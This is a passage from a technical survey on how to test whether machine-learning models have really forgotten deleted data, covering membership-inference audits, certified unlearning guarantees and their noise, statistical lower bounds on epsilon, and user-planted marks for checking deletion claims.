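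An early large-scale evaluation of this kind was a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to make a model that predicts age from photographs forget the faces of some of its users. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how the organizers scored the entries. For each deleted photograph, they collected logit-scaled scores from 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They tried many rules for separating the two groups, using either one threshold or a pair of thresholds, and estimated ε from each rule's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR):

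ε = max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

The organizers took "unlearned" as the null hypothesis. Swapping the hypotheses only exchanges FPR and FNR, so it doesn't change ε.

The evaluators kept the largest ε for each photograph, on the principle that unlearning should withstand the strongest attack. An entry's credit for a photograph halved with every additional 0.5 of ε, and its forgetting score was its average credit across all the deleted photographs.

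The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If 5 of the 512 unlearned models and 1 of the 512 retrained models exceed some threshold, the formula gives ε = 1.6, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The competition's numbers were therefore useful for ranking methods but were not lower bounds on ε. To get a lower bound from an attack, we have to control this error.

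To save computation, the organizers also produced all 512 unlearned models from one original model, so the results didn't reflect variation in the original training. When Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with fresh original models, they found that the single-original version had underestimated one leading entry. Apart from that version, the ranking was stable, and several entries scored better than previously published methods.

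Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA directly into U-LiRA, which fits one Gaussian to an example's scores from models that had unlearned it and another to its scores from models trained without it. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one separately unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures, which gave 10,240 unlearned models.

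Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simpler attack that used one rule for all pictures were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning by the two strongest methods, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler attack's. The simpler attack therefore made unlearning look more successful than it was. It still ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order and takes less compute, so it may be good enough for choosing between them.

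The results varied greatly between pictures. Every unlearning method made some of the forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. Results for a single picture also depended on the random order of the batches. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models unlearn one picture whose two score distributions were well separated, and U-LiRA still misclassified ten of the models.

Unlearning clearly overshot when researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 100 random strings of characters and then tried to remove them. The strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning. With further passes, the model's losses on them became unusually high, and by the tenth pass the attack was as successful as before unlearning. A test for unusually low losses alone would have missed this.

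U-LiRA needs a different decision rule for an audit at a chosen α. Hayes and colleagues label an example a member whenever membership is the more probable explanation, and they report average accuracy. Their language model experiment used only ten reference models per group, which is too few to set a strict threshold. They also deleted 100 or 200 examples at a time, so their results don't show how detectable a single deletion would be.

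### The 20% detection rate in RULI

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that U-LiRA combines two tests that should be separate. An unlearning procedure can change a model's outputs on examples it was never asked to forget. So if an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, the cause may be the procedure rather than a remaining trace of the deleted example.

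The RULI framework includes a privacy test and an efficacy test. The privacy test compares models that unlearned an example with models that never trained on it but unlearned other examples by the same procedure. The efficacy test compares the unlearned models with retrained ones.

The privacy test and the efficacy test can give very different results. ℓ1-sparse unlearning, for example, sets the smallest weights to zero and then fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. At a 1% false positive rate, the privacy test detected 1.4% of the unlearned pictures and the efficacy test detected 23.3%. The procedure had clearly changed the outputs, but one could tell little from them about whether a picture had been in the training data.

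Naderloui and colleagues report that RULI's true positive rate was at least 20% at a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the unlearning method GA+, which raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent and then fine-tunes on the remaining data. The true positive rate depends heavily on which pictures they tested. They first used LiRA to find "vulnerable" pictures, which the original models had memorized strongly, and "protected" ones, which they had not.

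| Pictures chosen as targets | Pictures tested | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 7% |
| Random, from one category | Same category | 3% |
| Vulnerable only | Vulnerable | 6% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Protected | 0% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Vulnerable | 22.75% |

The detection rate exceeded 20% only for vulnerable pictures that the model unlearned together with protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over both kinds of picture makes them too weak to remove the vulnerable ones. That explanation would not apply to a single deleted point, so the 22.75% rate is a poor guide to the chance of detecting one.

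The choice of targets also explains most of RULI's advantage over U-LiRA. For SCRUB, a method that trains the model away from its original predictions on the forget set, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random pictures from one category. Switching to vulnerable pictures mixed with protected ones raised the detection rate to 8.6%, and replacing U-LiRA with RULI raised it to 11.8%.

These percentages are also imprecise. One experiment's test set included 250 pictures the model had never trained on, so a 1% false positive rate means only two or three pictures.

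### Checking the comparison on retrained models

Some evaluations avoid training many reference models by comparing different examples within one unlearned model. If an attack can't tell the deleted examples from unseen ones, the evaluator counts this as successful forgetting. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out that a model retrained without the deleted examples doesn't necessarily get the best score, because those examples may be easier or harder than the unseen ones.

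One solution is to average over all the ways of dividing the data, so that each example appears in the forget set as often as in the unseen set. Any bias toward particular examples then cancels out, and the attack has exactly zero advantage against retraining. This gives a well-calibrated score for an unlearning procedure, but it doesn't show whether one deleted point left a trace in one model.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found a severe case of this problem in language models. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. They used AUC to measure how well a loss-based score separated the deleted documents from documents the benchmark labeled as unseen. AUC is the probability that a random document from one group scores higher than a random document from the other, so 0.5 means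 no separation.

Since the retrained models had never been fine-tuned on the deleted documents, the AUC should have been close to 0.5. On a benchmark of research papers, it was about 0.47 for both models. On a benchmark of books, it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, so the score separated the groups well even though the deletion was exact. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted books with unused ones from the same source, Qwen's AUC moved to 0.523, which showed that the original comparison had mostly detected a difference between two collections of books.

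An AUC near 0.5 can also be misleading. Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent tested on the research papers brought the average AUC close to 0.5, but only by wrecking the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at least twelvefold on documents the model was supposed to remember.

### Methods with few or no reference models

Three methods published in 2026 avoid most of this training by testing groups of deleted examples. They give very different kinds of result.

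*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that training makes a model's internal responses to its training examples depend on one another. The test splits the deleted examples into two halves and measures the dependence between them with a kernel-based statistic, repeating this for 200 random pairings. It does the same for known training examples and known unseen examples. The unlearning counts as successful if the results for the deleted examples are closer to those for the unseen examples than to those for the training examples.

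On retrained image classifiers, the method worked much better with larger groups. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 with 400 examples and was at least 0.73 with 2,000. However, the method may be measuring a difference in spread rather than dependence between examples, because the statistic, averaged over random pairings, depends only on how spread out the responses are within each half.

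Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a failed membership attack doesn't prove forgetting, because unlearned examples can end up with internal features unlike those of either training or unseen examples. Their method, statistical membership inference, models the features of the deleted examples as a mixture,

(1 − ρ) · training examples + ρ · unseen examples,

and finds the ρ that fits best. A value of 1 means that the deleted examples look entirely like unseen ones. This sits awkwardly with their own argument, since features unlike those of either group can't be a mixture of the two. Also, ρ can't exceed 1, so a procedure that overshoots may receive a perfect score.

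The reported range covers the middle 90% of the ρ values obtained by resampling the deleted examples. It shows how sensitive the estimate is to the choice of examples, but it doesn't include variation from the training seed.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* describes a method that needs both the original and the unlearned model. It uses four measures of how much each example's internal representation changed between the two models, and checks whether the representations of deleted examples changed more than those of similar examples that stayed in the training data. At least two of the measures have to show a strong effect.

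When the deletion covered 10% of the training data, the method accepted 96% of retrained models. The method accepted about 4% of models when the provider had deleted only a quarter of the requested examples, and 65% when the provider had deleted three quarters. A large change does not necessarily mean forgetting. When the provider instead trained the model further on the supposedly deleted examples, the method accepted about 7% of the models.

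| Method | Null hypothesis | Is the false-alarm rate calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Subset independence | None for the final verdict | No, the nearer reference group decides |
| Statistical membership inference | None, the result is an estimate of ρ | No |
| Representation-based verification | The deleted examples changed no more than similar retained ones | Yes, if the two groups are exchangeable under the null |

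Zhang and colleagues use a significance test, with a threshold of 0.01, only to show that training and unseen examples give different results. In representation-based verification, rejecting the null is evidence of unlearning. Its α therefore limits the rate of false assurances when nothing specific happened to the deleted examples, but not the rate of false accusations against honest providers.

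None of the three is suitable for one deleted point. A single example can't be split into halves, and it has no covariance or distribution to fit. Representation-based verification uses as many retained examples as deleted ones, so with one of each, the labels can be assigned in only two ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

### What an earlier checkpoint adds

An auditor with access to the model from before the deletion can measure how much the loss on each record changed. Some texts are harder to predict than others whether or not a model has trained on them, and subtracting the earlier loss removes most of this difference. LiRA's reference models serve a similar purpose, but training them takes far more computation than keeping an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

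Gulati and Wunder used their exactly retrained language models to compare how well detectors with three levels of access could tell the 200 deleted documents from those that remained in the training data. One detector used only the released model's loss, another used the change in loss between the two checkpoints, and two more also used gradients.

| Detector | Checkpoints | Gradient calculations per document | Seconds per document |
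|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the released model | 1 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Change in loss | 2 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Alignment of the gradient with the change in weights | 2 | 1 | 0.108 |
| Change in the size of the gradient | 2 | 2 | 0.220 |

The change in loss and the gradient alignment were the best detectors for both models and both collections of documents, with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999. Their average AUCs never differed by more than 0.0014, and neither was consistently better. The second checkpoint was therefore very useful, but gradients required more computation without reliably improving detection. Three training runs in each setting might not be enough to reveal a small advantage for either detector.

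The models had been retrained without the documents, so the high detection rates came from the rise in loss that correct deletion should cause, not from a failure to delete. An auditor could use this as evidence that the provider removed something. But anyone else who had both checkpoints could find out which people had asked for their data to be deleted.

For the research papers, fine-tuning again on all 1,000 documents with a new seed changed the loss on the 200 documents by about 0.1% as much as deleting them did. For the books, the figure was 0.8%. An ordinary update on new documents, with no deletion, changed the loss by 6% to 13% as much as deletion did. These are averages over 200 documents after six passes of fine-tuning, so the effect of deleting one document could be much harder to separate from the effect of a new seed or an ordinary update.

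### Searching for rare deletions

A detector that works well on balanced groups can still produce mostly false alarms when deletions are rare. Suppose one record has been deleted for every 100 that have not, and someone tests them all at α = 0.05 with 64% power, which corresponds to d = 2. For each deleted record, the test flags 0.64 deleted records and 100 × 0.05 = 5 others on average. The share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

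0.64/(0.64 + 5) = 0.11.

About 11% of the flagged records had been deleted. Using α = 0.001 would raise that share to about 58%, but the test would then detect only 14% of the deleted records.

Gulati and Wunder made the same kind of projection for their two best detectors. They flagged as many documents as had been deleted, measured the error rates, and assumed that these rates would stay the same with one deleted document per 100 others. Although the detectors' AUCs were above 0.99, the projected precision ranged from 37% to 79%.

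An auditor who tests only the record named in a deletion request doesn't have to search through 100 others. The chance that a flag is correct then depends on how often deletions fail, as in the first section's example of 1,000 providers.

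## Testing a guaranteed limit on how distinguishable an unlearned model may be

Certified unlearning procedures come with a proof that their output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a model that never used the deleted data. A test can refute such a guarantee by detecting deleted data more often than ε and δ allow, but it can't prove that the guarantee holds.

### What the unlearned model has to resemble

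*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) requires the guarantee to hold for every dataset and every deleted point, so a single counterexample refutes it.

They also explain how unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted example. Suppose a linear model has a separate weight for each training example, and training leaves that weight at exactly zero if the example is absent. If deletion reduces the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there.

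Definitions of certified unlearning differ in what they compare the unlearned model with. Guo and colleagues compare it with a model produced by ordinary retraining. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows comparison with the output of any algorithm that sees only the retained data. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses a special case of that definition, in which the provider retrains without the deleted point and then runs the same unlearning procedure with an empty forget set.

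| Reference | Does training have to be random? | Could a useless model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | Yes, except for exact unlearning | No, unless retraining also gives useless models |
| Any algorithm that sees only the retained data | No | Yes |
| The same procedure with an empty forget set | No | Yes |

The broader references avoid penalizing a provider for an honest difference in training settings. But a procedure that replaced every model with the same useless one would satisfy the guarantee under both of them with ε = 0, so a certificate needs a separate measure of accuracy. The choice of reference also affects what a test can refute. If a procedure adds noise to the weights, a test may easily tell its output from ordinary retrained models, but this would refute only a guarantee that uses ordinary retraining as the reference.

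### How noise hides the error of a Newton update

Many certified methods first estimate the retrained weights and then add enough noise to hide the error in the estimate. A model with one weight can illustrate this.

Suppose a clinic predicts that each patient will make e^w visits a year, and the loss for a patient who makes x visits is e^w − xw. The total loss is lowest when e^w equals the average number of visits. If 100 patients average 5 visits, training gives w = ln 5 = 1.6094. A patient who made 25 visits then asks for deletion. The other 99 average 4.798, so retraining would give w = 1.5682, a shift of 0.0412.

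A Newton update approximates the retrained weight without retraining. It divides the slope of the loss on the remaining data by its curvature and subtracts the result from the weight. At w = 1.6094, the slope is 99 × 5 − 475 = 20 and the curvature is 99 × 5 = 495, so the weight falls by 20/495 = 0.0404, to 1.5690. This is 0.00084 above the retrained weight, so the update makes about 98% of the change that retraining would.

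The remaining error would still reveal the deletion. This training involves no randomness, so anyone who knew the other 99 records could calculate the retrained weight and see that the clinic's model has a different one.

The clinic therefore adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The reference is a retrained weight with the same noise, so the two distributions are bell curves with centers 0.00084 apart, and

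d = 0.00084/σ.

The clinic chose a signal-to-noise ratio of d = 0.5 and calculated the noise it required, σ = 0.0017. This limits the power of any test on the weight to 13% at α = 0.05. Without the Newton update, the clinic would need 49 times as much noise for the same d.

A real provider can't measure the remaining error without retraining, so it uses a proven upper limit. For linear models with a convex loss, Guo and colleagues prove a limit r on the gradient that remains after the update. They add noise during training, as a random linear term in the loss, so ordinary retraining is also random and can serve as the reference. Noise with standard deviation σ = c·r/ε gives a guarantee with δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2). The signal-to-noise ratio d is then at most r/σ = ε/c. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is 4.39 and d is at most 0.23.

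In its comparison of certified methods, *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) lists the resulting noise for a Newton update as

σ = 4LG²·√(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / (λ²(n − 1)ε).

Here G is an upper limit on the size of any one example's gradient, L is an upper limit on how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of regularization, which penalizes large weights. More training data reduces the noise required, while weaker regularization increases it sharply. Least-squares regression needs no noise, because its curvature is constant and one Newton update gives exactly the retrained weights.

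The error can build up over repeated deletions. Guo and colleagues show that the limit on the remaining gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so noise chosen for ten deletions doesn't support the same guarantee after twenty.

### Matching the noise to the deleted point

Setting the noise for the worst possible deletion adds more than most points need. In the clinic example, deleting a patient with exactly 5 visits would not change the average, so that deletion would need no noise.

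Benarroch and colleagues set the noise separately for each deletion request. They train without noise, recording how much each example moves the weights at every step. To delete a point, they train with noise for a few more steps on the remaining data. To get the noise level, they add up the point's recorded movements, counting earlier ones less if later steps shrink their effect, and divide the total by the chosen d. In experiments on a dataset of indoor images, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between points.

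Each of these guarantees covers only one request on one dataset. The noise level depends on the deleted point, so publishing it would reveal something about that point. The main guarantee doesn't cover this, and Benarroch and colleagues calculate the privacy loss separately.

### Guarantees for neural networks

Guarantees for Newton-based unlearning usually assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by limiting the weights directly. Their simplest baseline, output perturbation, shrinks any weight vector longer than C to length C. Any two resulting vectors are at most 2C apart, so enough added noise can hide the difference. But for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each weight needs a standard deviation of about 19C, which would wreck most models.

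Their model clipping method spreads the noise over many steps. Each step trains on the retained data, limits the length of the weight vector to C, and adds noise. This multiplies δ by a factor below 1, which comes from setting d = 2C/σ in the formula for δ in the section on significance levels. At ε = 1 and d = 4, for example, δ falls by about 7% per step. Once δ is low enough, ordinary training on the retained data restores some of the lost accuracy. This can't weaken the guarantee because it doesn't use the deleted data.

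### Gaussian certifiability and the second Newton step

Pandey and colleagues propose a guarantee, Gaussian certifiability, that specifies a whole trade-off curve. It requires that no test can distinguish a procedure's output from the reference better than the best test can distinguish two bell curves separated by a chosen ratio. This ratio, which they call ε, is the same quantity as d.

The guarantee may fail for a small fraction of datasets, because the error of a Newton update can be arbitrarily large in the worst case when a model has about as many weights as training examples. A theorem gives a limit R that the error rarely exceeds, and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation R/d to every weight provides the guarantee.

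They prove that after only one Newton update, the difference in accuracy from retraining vanishes as the model and dataset grow together. This seems to contradict Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), who concluded in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that even a single deletion requires two updates.

The disagreement comes from the kind of guarantee. Zou and colleagues require δ = 0, which Gaussian noise can't satisfy, so they use a form of Laplace noise with heavier tails. For p weights, its standard deviation per weight is about √p·R/ε. With 10,000 weights, this is 100 times the Gaussian noise for the same R and the same value of ε or d. After one update, R shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If p grows in proportion to n, the factor of √p cancels this decrease and the noise never becomes small. A second update reduces R enough to make the noise small.

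The second update therefore makes up for accuracy lost to the noise, rather than removing a trace that Gaussian noise would have failed to hide. In high dimensions, the Laplace noise usually hides far more than necessary. For ε = 0.75 and 10,000 weights, its effective signal-to-noise ratio is only about 0.75/√10,000 = 0.0075. The extra noise protects against extremely rare outcomes, which a provider can't ignore under a guarantee with δ = 0.

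Pandey and colleagues checked this with logistic regression models that had as many weights as training examples, from 500 to 5,000. They deleted one example with one Newton update and set the ratio to 0.75. The difference in loss between the unlearned and retrained models on new examples fell by about two thirds for every tenfold increase in size with Gaussian noise, but hardly changed with Laplace noise.

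The two guarantees aren't equally strict. At α = 0.001, a Gaussian guarantee with a ratio of 0.75 allows a test to reach about 1% power, while ε = 0.75 with δ = 0 allows only 0.2%. Pandey and colleagues' proof covers only regularized linear models with a convex loss, so it doesn't establish that one update is enough for a neural network.

### How a test refutes a guarantee

The ceiling on power from (ε, δ)-indistinguishability also works in reverse. If a test has a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR, then

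ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose a test flags 500 of 1,000 unlearned models and 50 of 1,000 reference models. With δ = 0, these rates gave a bound of 2.3 in the section on significance levels.

Measured rates can differ from the true ones by chance, so the researcher should use a low estimate of TPR and a high estimate of FPR. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates these limits exactly from the counts. Here it gives a TPR of at least 0.469 and an FPR of at most 0.065, with at least 95% confidence that both limits hold. The lower bound on ε falls to 1.97, which refutes a claim of ε = 1 but not one of ε = 2.

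With small counts, the correction can remove the evidence. For example, the estimate of ε = 1.6 in the section on model outputs came from five flagged models in one group and one in the other. After the correction, those counts give no positive lower bound on ε.

In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) apply the uncorrected ratio to individual examples and suggest that ln(TPR/FPR) for an unlearned example should stay below a small value such as 0.01. This would be very hard to verify, because if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0, the two rates can differ by at most half a percentage point. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 100,000 models on each side.

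Gu and colleagues test with much less computation by training one model with the example and one without it, then running each on many altered copies of the picture. But variation between copies of a picture can't replace variation between training seeds. Their experiments also raise the concern that unlearning some examples can make others in the retained data easier to identify.

### The ceiling set by the number of trials

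Even a perfect test can refute only fairly small values of ε unless the researcher runs a huge number of trials. If a test flags none of N reference models, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3.7/N, allowing a 2.5% risk of error. Since TPR can't exceed 1, the lower bound on ε can't exceed about

ln(N/3.7).

| Reference models, with none flagged | Highest possible lower bound on ε |
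|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Refuting a claim of ε = 20 would take about 1.8 billion reference models. With only five models of each kind, the researcher can't refute any claim, because the upper limit on each error rate is 52% even if the test makes no mistakes.

### Guessing thousands of deletions at once

One way around this ceiling is to make many guesses about each model, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo do in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Their auditor can run both the training and the unlearning procedure.

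The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, with 4,500 pictures set aside as candidates for deletion. Each run trained a model on a random half of these candidates plus 40,500 retained pictures, and then unlearned that half. For the methods without a guarantee, the auditor labeled the 1,500 candidates most likely to have been deleted and the 1,500 most likely never to have been used. It abstained on the other 1,500, where its guesses would have been least reliable. The overlap score is the number of correct labels, which averages 1,500 for random guesses.

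The auditor based its guesses on 50 earlier calibration runs, comparing each picture's scores when the picture had been deleted with its scores when it had never been used, much as LiRA does. The auditor also had access to the initial weights and the order of the data, which removed much of the noise that could have hidden a trace.

The retained data are the same whichever half is chosen, so if the guarantee holds with δ = 0, every unlearned model is within ε of the same reference, and any two are within 2ε of each other. This limits how often the auditor can guess the chosen half correctly, so a high overlap score is evidence against a small ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues average the overlap score over several runs and find the largest ε that this average lets them reject with at most a 5% risk of error.

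The next table gives their lower bounds on ε. In the second version of the experiment, almost all the candidate pictures came from different categories than the retained ones.

| Method | Random pictures | Pictures from different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 |
| Alternating fine-tuning and gradient ascent | about 100 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | about 82 | 84 |
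| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | about 80 | 86 |
| Model clipping | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian-based update is a Newton-style method whose proof assumes a convex loss, according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues. They used it on a neural network, where the loss is not convex, and it had a higher bound than any of the methods without a guarantee. A provider therefore can't rely on the proof when using the method outside its conditions.

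More noise reduced the bound, but at a high cost in accuracy.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Lower bound on ε | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

Results also varied between datasets. Gradient ascent had a bound of about 80 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

### What the large bounds mean for one deleted point

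Each CIFAR-100 run deleted 2,250 pictures, so the bounds reflect their combined trace. By the paper's formula, a bound of 142.5 corresponds to correct guesses on only about 71% of the 3,000 pictures the auditor labeled, and a bound of 80 corresponds to about 66%. Thousands of fairly unreliable guesses can together provide overwhelming evidence that a method failed to match its reference, even if nobody could be confident about any one picture.

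With one deleted point, the auditor gets only one guess per run, so the largest ε they can refute is again ln(N/3.7), where N is the number of runs on each side. Sarmasarkar and colleagues report that a run took at least 45 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 runs on each side would take at least 15,000 GPU-hours, and the auditor still couldn't refute any claim above ε = 7.9.

Their main theorem also covers only δ = 0, but guarantees based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. Their extension to positive δ multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses, which is so large in the CIFAR-100 experiments that even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the result useless.

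There is a simpler reason to think the large bounds don't depend on this restriction. The reference model is the same whichever half was deleted, so guesses based on it can be right only by chance. If such guesses score at least v with probability q, the guarantee implies that guesses based on an unlearned model do so with probability at most e^ε·q + δ. For a score of 71% on 3,000 guesses, q is roughly e^(−285), so a small δ would hardly change the conclusion.

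### Why a bound of zero proves little

For model clipping, the auditor did no better than chance, even when the claimed ε was 100,000. But this experiment could not have refuted a claim that large. The noise made individual pictures too hard to identify, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the 4,500 pictures into six batches and had the auditor guess which three had been deleted. There are only 20 possible answers, so even if the auditor had been right in all 100 runs, the lower bound on ε would have been about 3.2.

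A bound of zero could mean that the noise hid the data much better than the proof guarantees, or that the auditor used a weak test. The experiment also tried only a few of the datasets and forget sets that the guarantee covers. Koloskova and Koyejo helped develop model clipping, so an audit by another team with a different attack would be useful.

*Rewind-to-Delete* also had small bounds. This method returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there without the deleted data, and adds noise at the end. Its guarantee requires every training step to use the whole dataset, and the noise grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore trained only briefly, and the original model's accuracy was about 4%. The test gives little evidence about whether the method could protect deleted data in a useful classifier.

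### Tighter tests on simple models

To find out how much of the gap between the claimed ε and the lower bound comes from weak tests, Sarmasarkar and colleagues turned to convex losses and tested the weights directly. They compared each procedure's output with that of the same procedure run with an empty forget set, which let them use the same δ as the guarantee. They fitted a Gaussian to the weights of 50 models of each kind, then classified 200,000 sets of weights drawn from the two fitted distributions. The 5% risk of error therefore doesn't account for errors in the fitted Gaussians.

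| Claimed ε | Lower bound for a Newton update with noise | Lower bound for output perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 10.2 |

The highest value measurable with about 100,000 draws of each kind is 10.2, so the true value for output perturbation could be higher. The Newton method reached 10.2 only at a claimed ε of 800.

These bounds are much closer to the claims than the bounds for neural networks were, although the forget sets again contained many points, chosen to have as much influence as possible. Most of the remaining gap for the Newton method probably comes from the proof rather than the test. The method has to add enough noise to hide the largest error the proof allows, but the actual error was at most 22% of that limit. In a similar experiment with logistic regression, the actual error was 0.003% of the limit, and the lower bound on ε was zero.

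## What an outsider can verify about a provider's deletion claim

Researchers who test unlearning guarantees can run the training and unlearning code as often as their computing resources allow. A user who asks a provider to delete a photograph can usually only query one released model for predictions. The user can't retrain the model and doesn't know the training seed or the rest of the data. Since the power of any test on one model is at most Φ(d − z), an ordinary photograph with a small d will usually leave no detectable trace.

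Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, cite Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. They note that European data protection authorities can inspect AI systems and impose penalties, so a regulator may be able to demand more than a user can. But a regulator who only queries the released model can verify about as much as a user can.

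Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. Lin and colleagues model an audit as a series of independent tests, and the provider must pass every one, so each extra test raises the risk of failing an honest provider. Tests on a single model also share its seed, so they aren't independent and add less power than independent tests would.

### Marking data before training

Users can make their data easier to trace by marking it before they hand it over. In *Athena* (2022), Sommer, Song and colleagues developed this idea from their 2020 paper. The user chooses a private mark, such as four particular pixels set to a fixed value, and a random target label. They add the mark to some of their pictures and relabel those pictures with the target label. A model trained on these pictures learns what security researchers call a backdoor, which makes it give the target label whenever the mark is present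 but handle unmarked pictures normally.

After requesting deletion, the user adds the mark to other pictures, queries the model with them and counts how often it gives the target label. The null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data, so α limits false accusations. If the model responds to the mark with probability r and the n responses are independent, the probability of exactly k responses is

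n!/(k!(n − k)!) · rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose r is 0.10 if the provider deleted the data and 0.50 if it did not. With ten queries, the user could choose any of these rules.

| Reject "deleted" at | α | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more responses | 0.070 | 0.95 |
| 4 or more responses | 0.013 | 0.83 |
| 5 or more responses | 0.002 | 0.62 |

To keep α at or below 0.05, a user would reject at four or more. With 30 queries, rejecting at ten or more gives an α of about 0.0005 and a power of 0.98.

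The user can estimate both response rates without training a model. Querying with the mark before requesting deletion gives the rate for undeleted data, and querying with a mark that was not in the training data estimates the rate after deletion.

In Sommer and colleagues' main experiments, 5% of users took part and each marked half of their examples. On CIFAR-10, models gave the target label 95.7% of the time for users whose data they had trained on and 7.8% of the time for other users. On ImageNet, the rates were 93.9% and 0.08%. The marks lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point.

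With 30 queries at α = 0.001, a user would have about a 4 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of missing a provider that did nothing, if every user's mark worked at the average CIFAR-10 rates. But some marks work better than others. When Sommer and colleagues accounted for this, a user acting alone had a 3.8% chance of missing such a provider. Pooling results lowered the chance to 0.1% for two users and below 0.001% for three.

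Differences between users can also cause false accusations. A few marks got high response rates from models that had never trained on them, probably because other users had chosen similar marks and the same target label. For users with these marks, the real false positive rate is much higher than the calculated α. More queries would only measure the misleading response rate more precisely.

### Marked groups and ordinary photographs

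Marks are easy to detect because a model that hadn't trained on them would rarely give the target label. The same is true of the cat mislabeled "chair", but with marks, dozens of examples teach the model the same odd association. An ordinary, correctly labeled photograph of a dog is harder to detect because it is a single example and a model would often label it correctly without having trained on it.

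The response rate rises with the number of marked examples. In an experiment on handwritten digits with only one participating user, it was 48% with 50 marked examples and 78% with 100. Sommer and colleagues say that users need at least a few tens of examples and must be able to alter them before training. Someone whose only photograph is already in the training data can't use this method.

They also tested unmarked data with a simple form of membership inference that compares the model's confidence with a threshold. Even with 30 examples per user, its power at α = 0.001 was only 5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on the handwritten digits. A stronger attack such as LiRA might do better, but it needs reference models. A user with one photograph would also have much less evidence.

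If a model still responds strongly to a mark after the deletion request, the marked examples probably still influence it. A low response rate supports the provider's claim about those examples. Applying that conclusion to someone else's unmarked photograph also assumes that the provider treats all deletion requests alike. Later training can weaken a mark, so the user should test soon after the request, although in one experiment further training on 3,840 new pictures reduced the response rate only slightly.

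### Marking the deletion request

A user who didn't plan ahead may still be able to mark the deletion request itself. *EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the user slightly alters the pictures they submit for deletion. Some unlearning procedures use these pictures to calculate how to change the weights. The user designs the alterations so that this change also makes the model misclassify certain other pictures, called targets, which it currently classifies correctly. If its predictions on the targets change as planned, the provider probably ran the procedure.

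The null hypothesis is that the provider did not unlearn the data, the reverse of the one in Athena, so α limits false assurances. With K classes, the null allows the model to misclassify targets at a rate of up to (K − 1)/K, which is the error rate of random guessing. If the observed rate over m queries is r, Wang and colleagues reject the null when

√(m − 1) · (r − (K − 1)/K) > t · √(r(1 − r)),

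where t is a critical value from Student's t-distribution.

This formula fails when the misclassification rate is 100%, the result they report most often. The right side is then zero, so two queries are enough to reject the null at any significance level. But with ten classes, a model that guessed at random would misclassify both targets 81% of the time. When all m targets are misclassified, an exact binomial test rejects the null only if 0.9ᵐ ≤ α, which requires at least 29 targets at α = 0.05 and 66 at α = 0.001.

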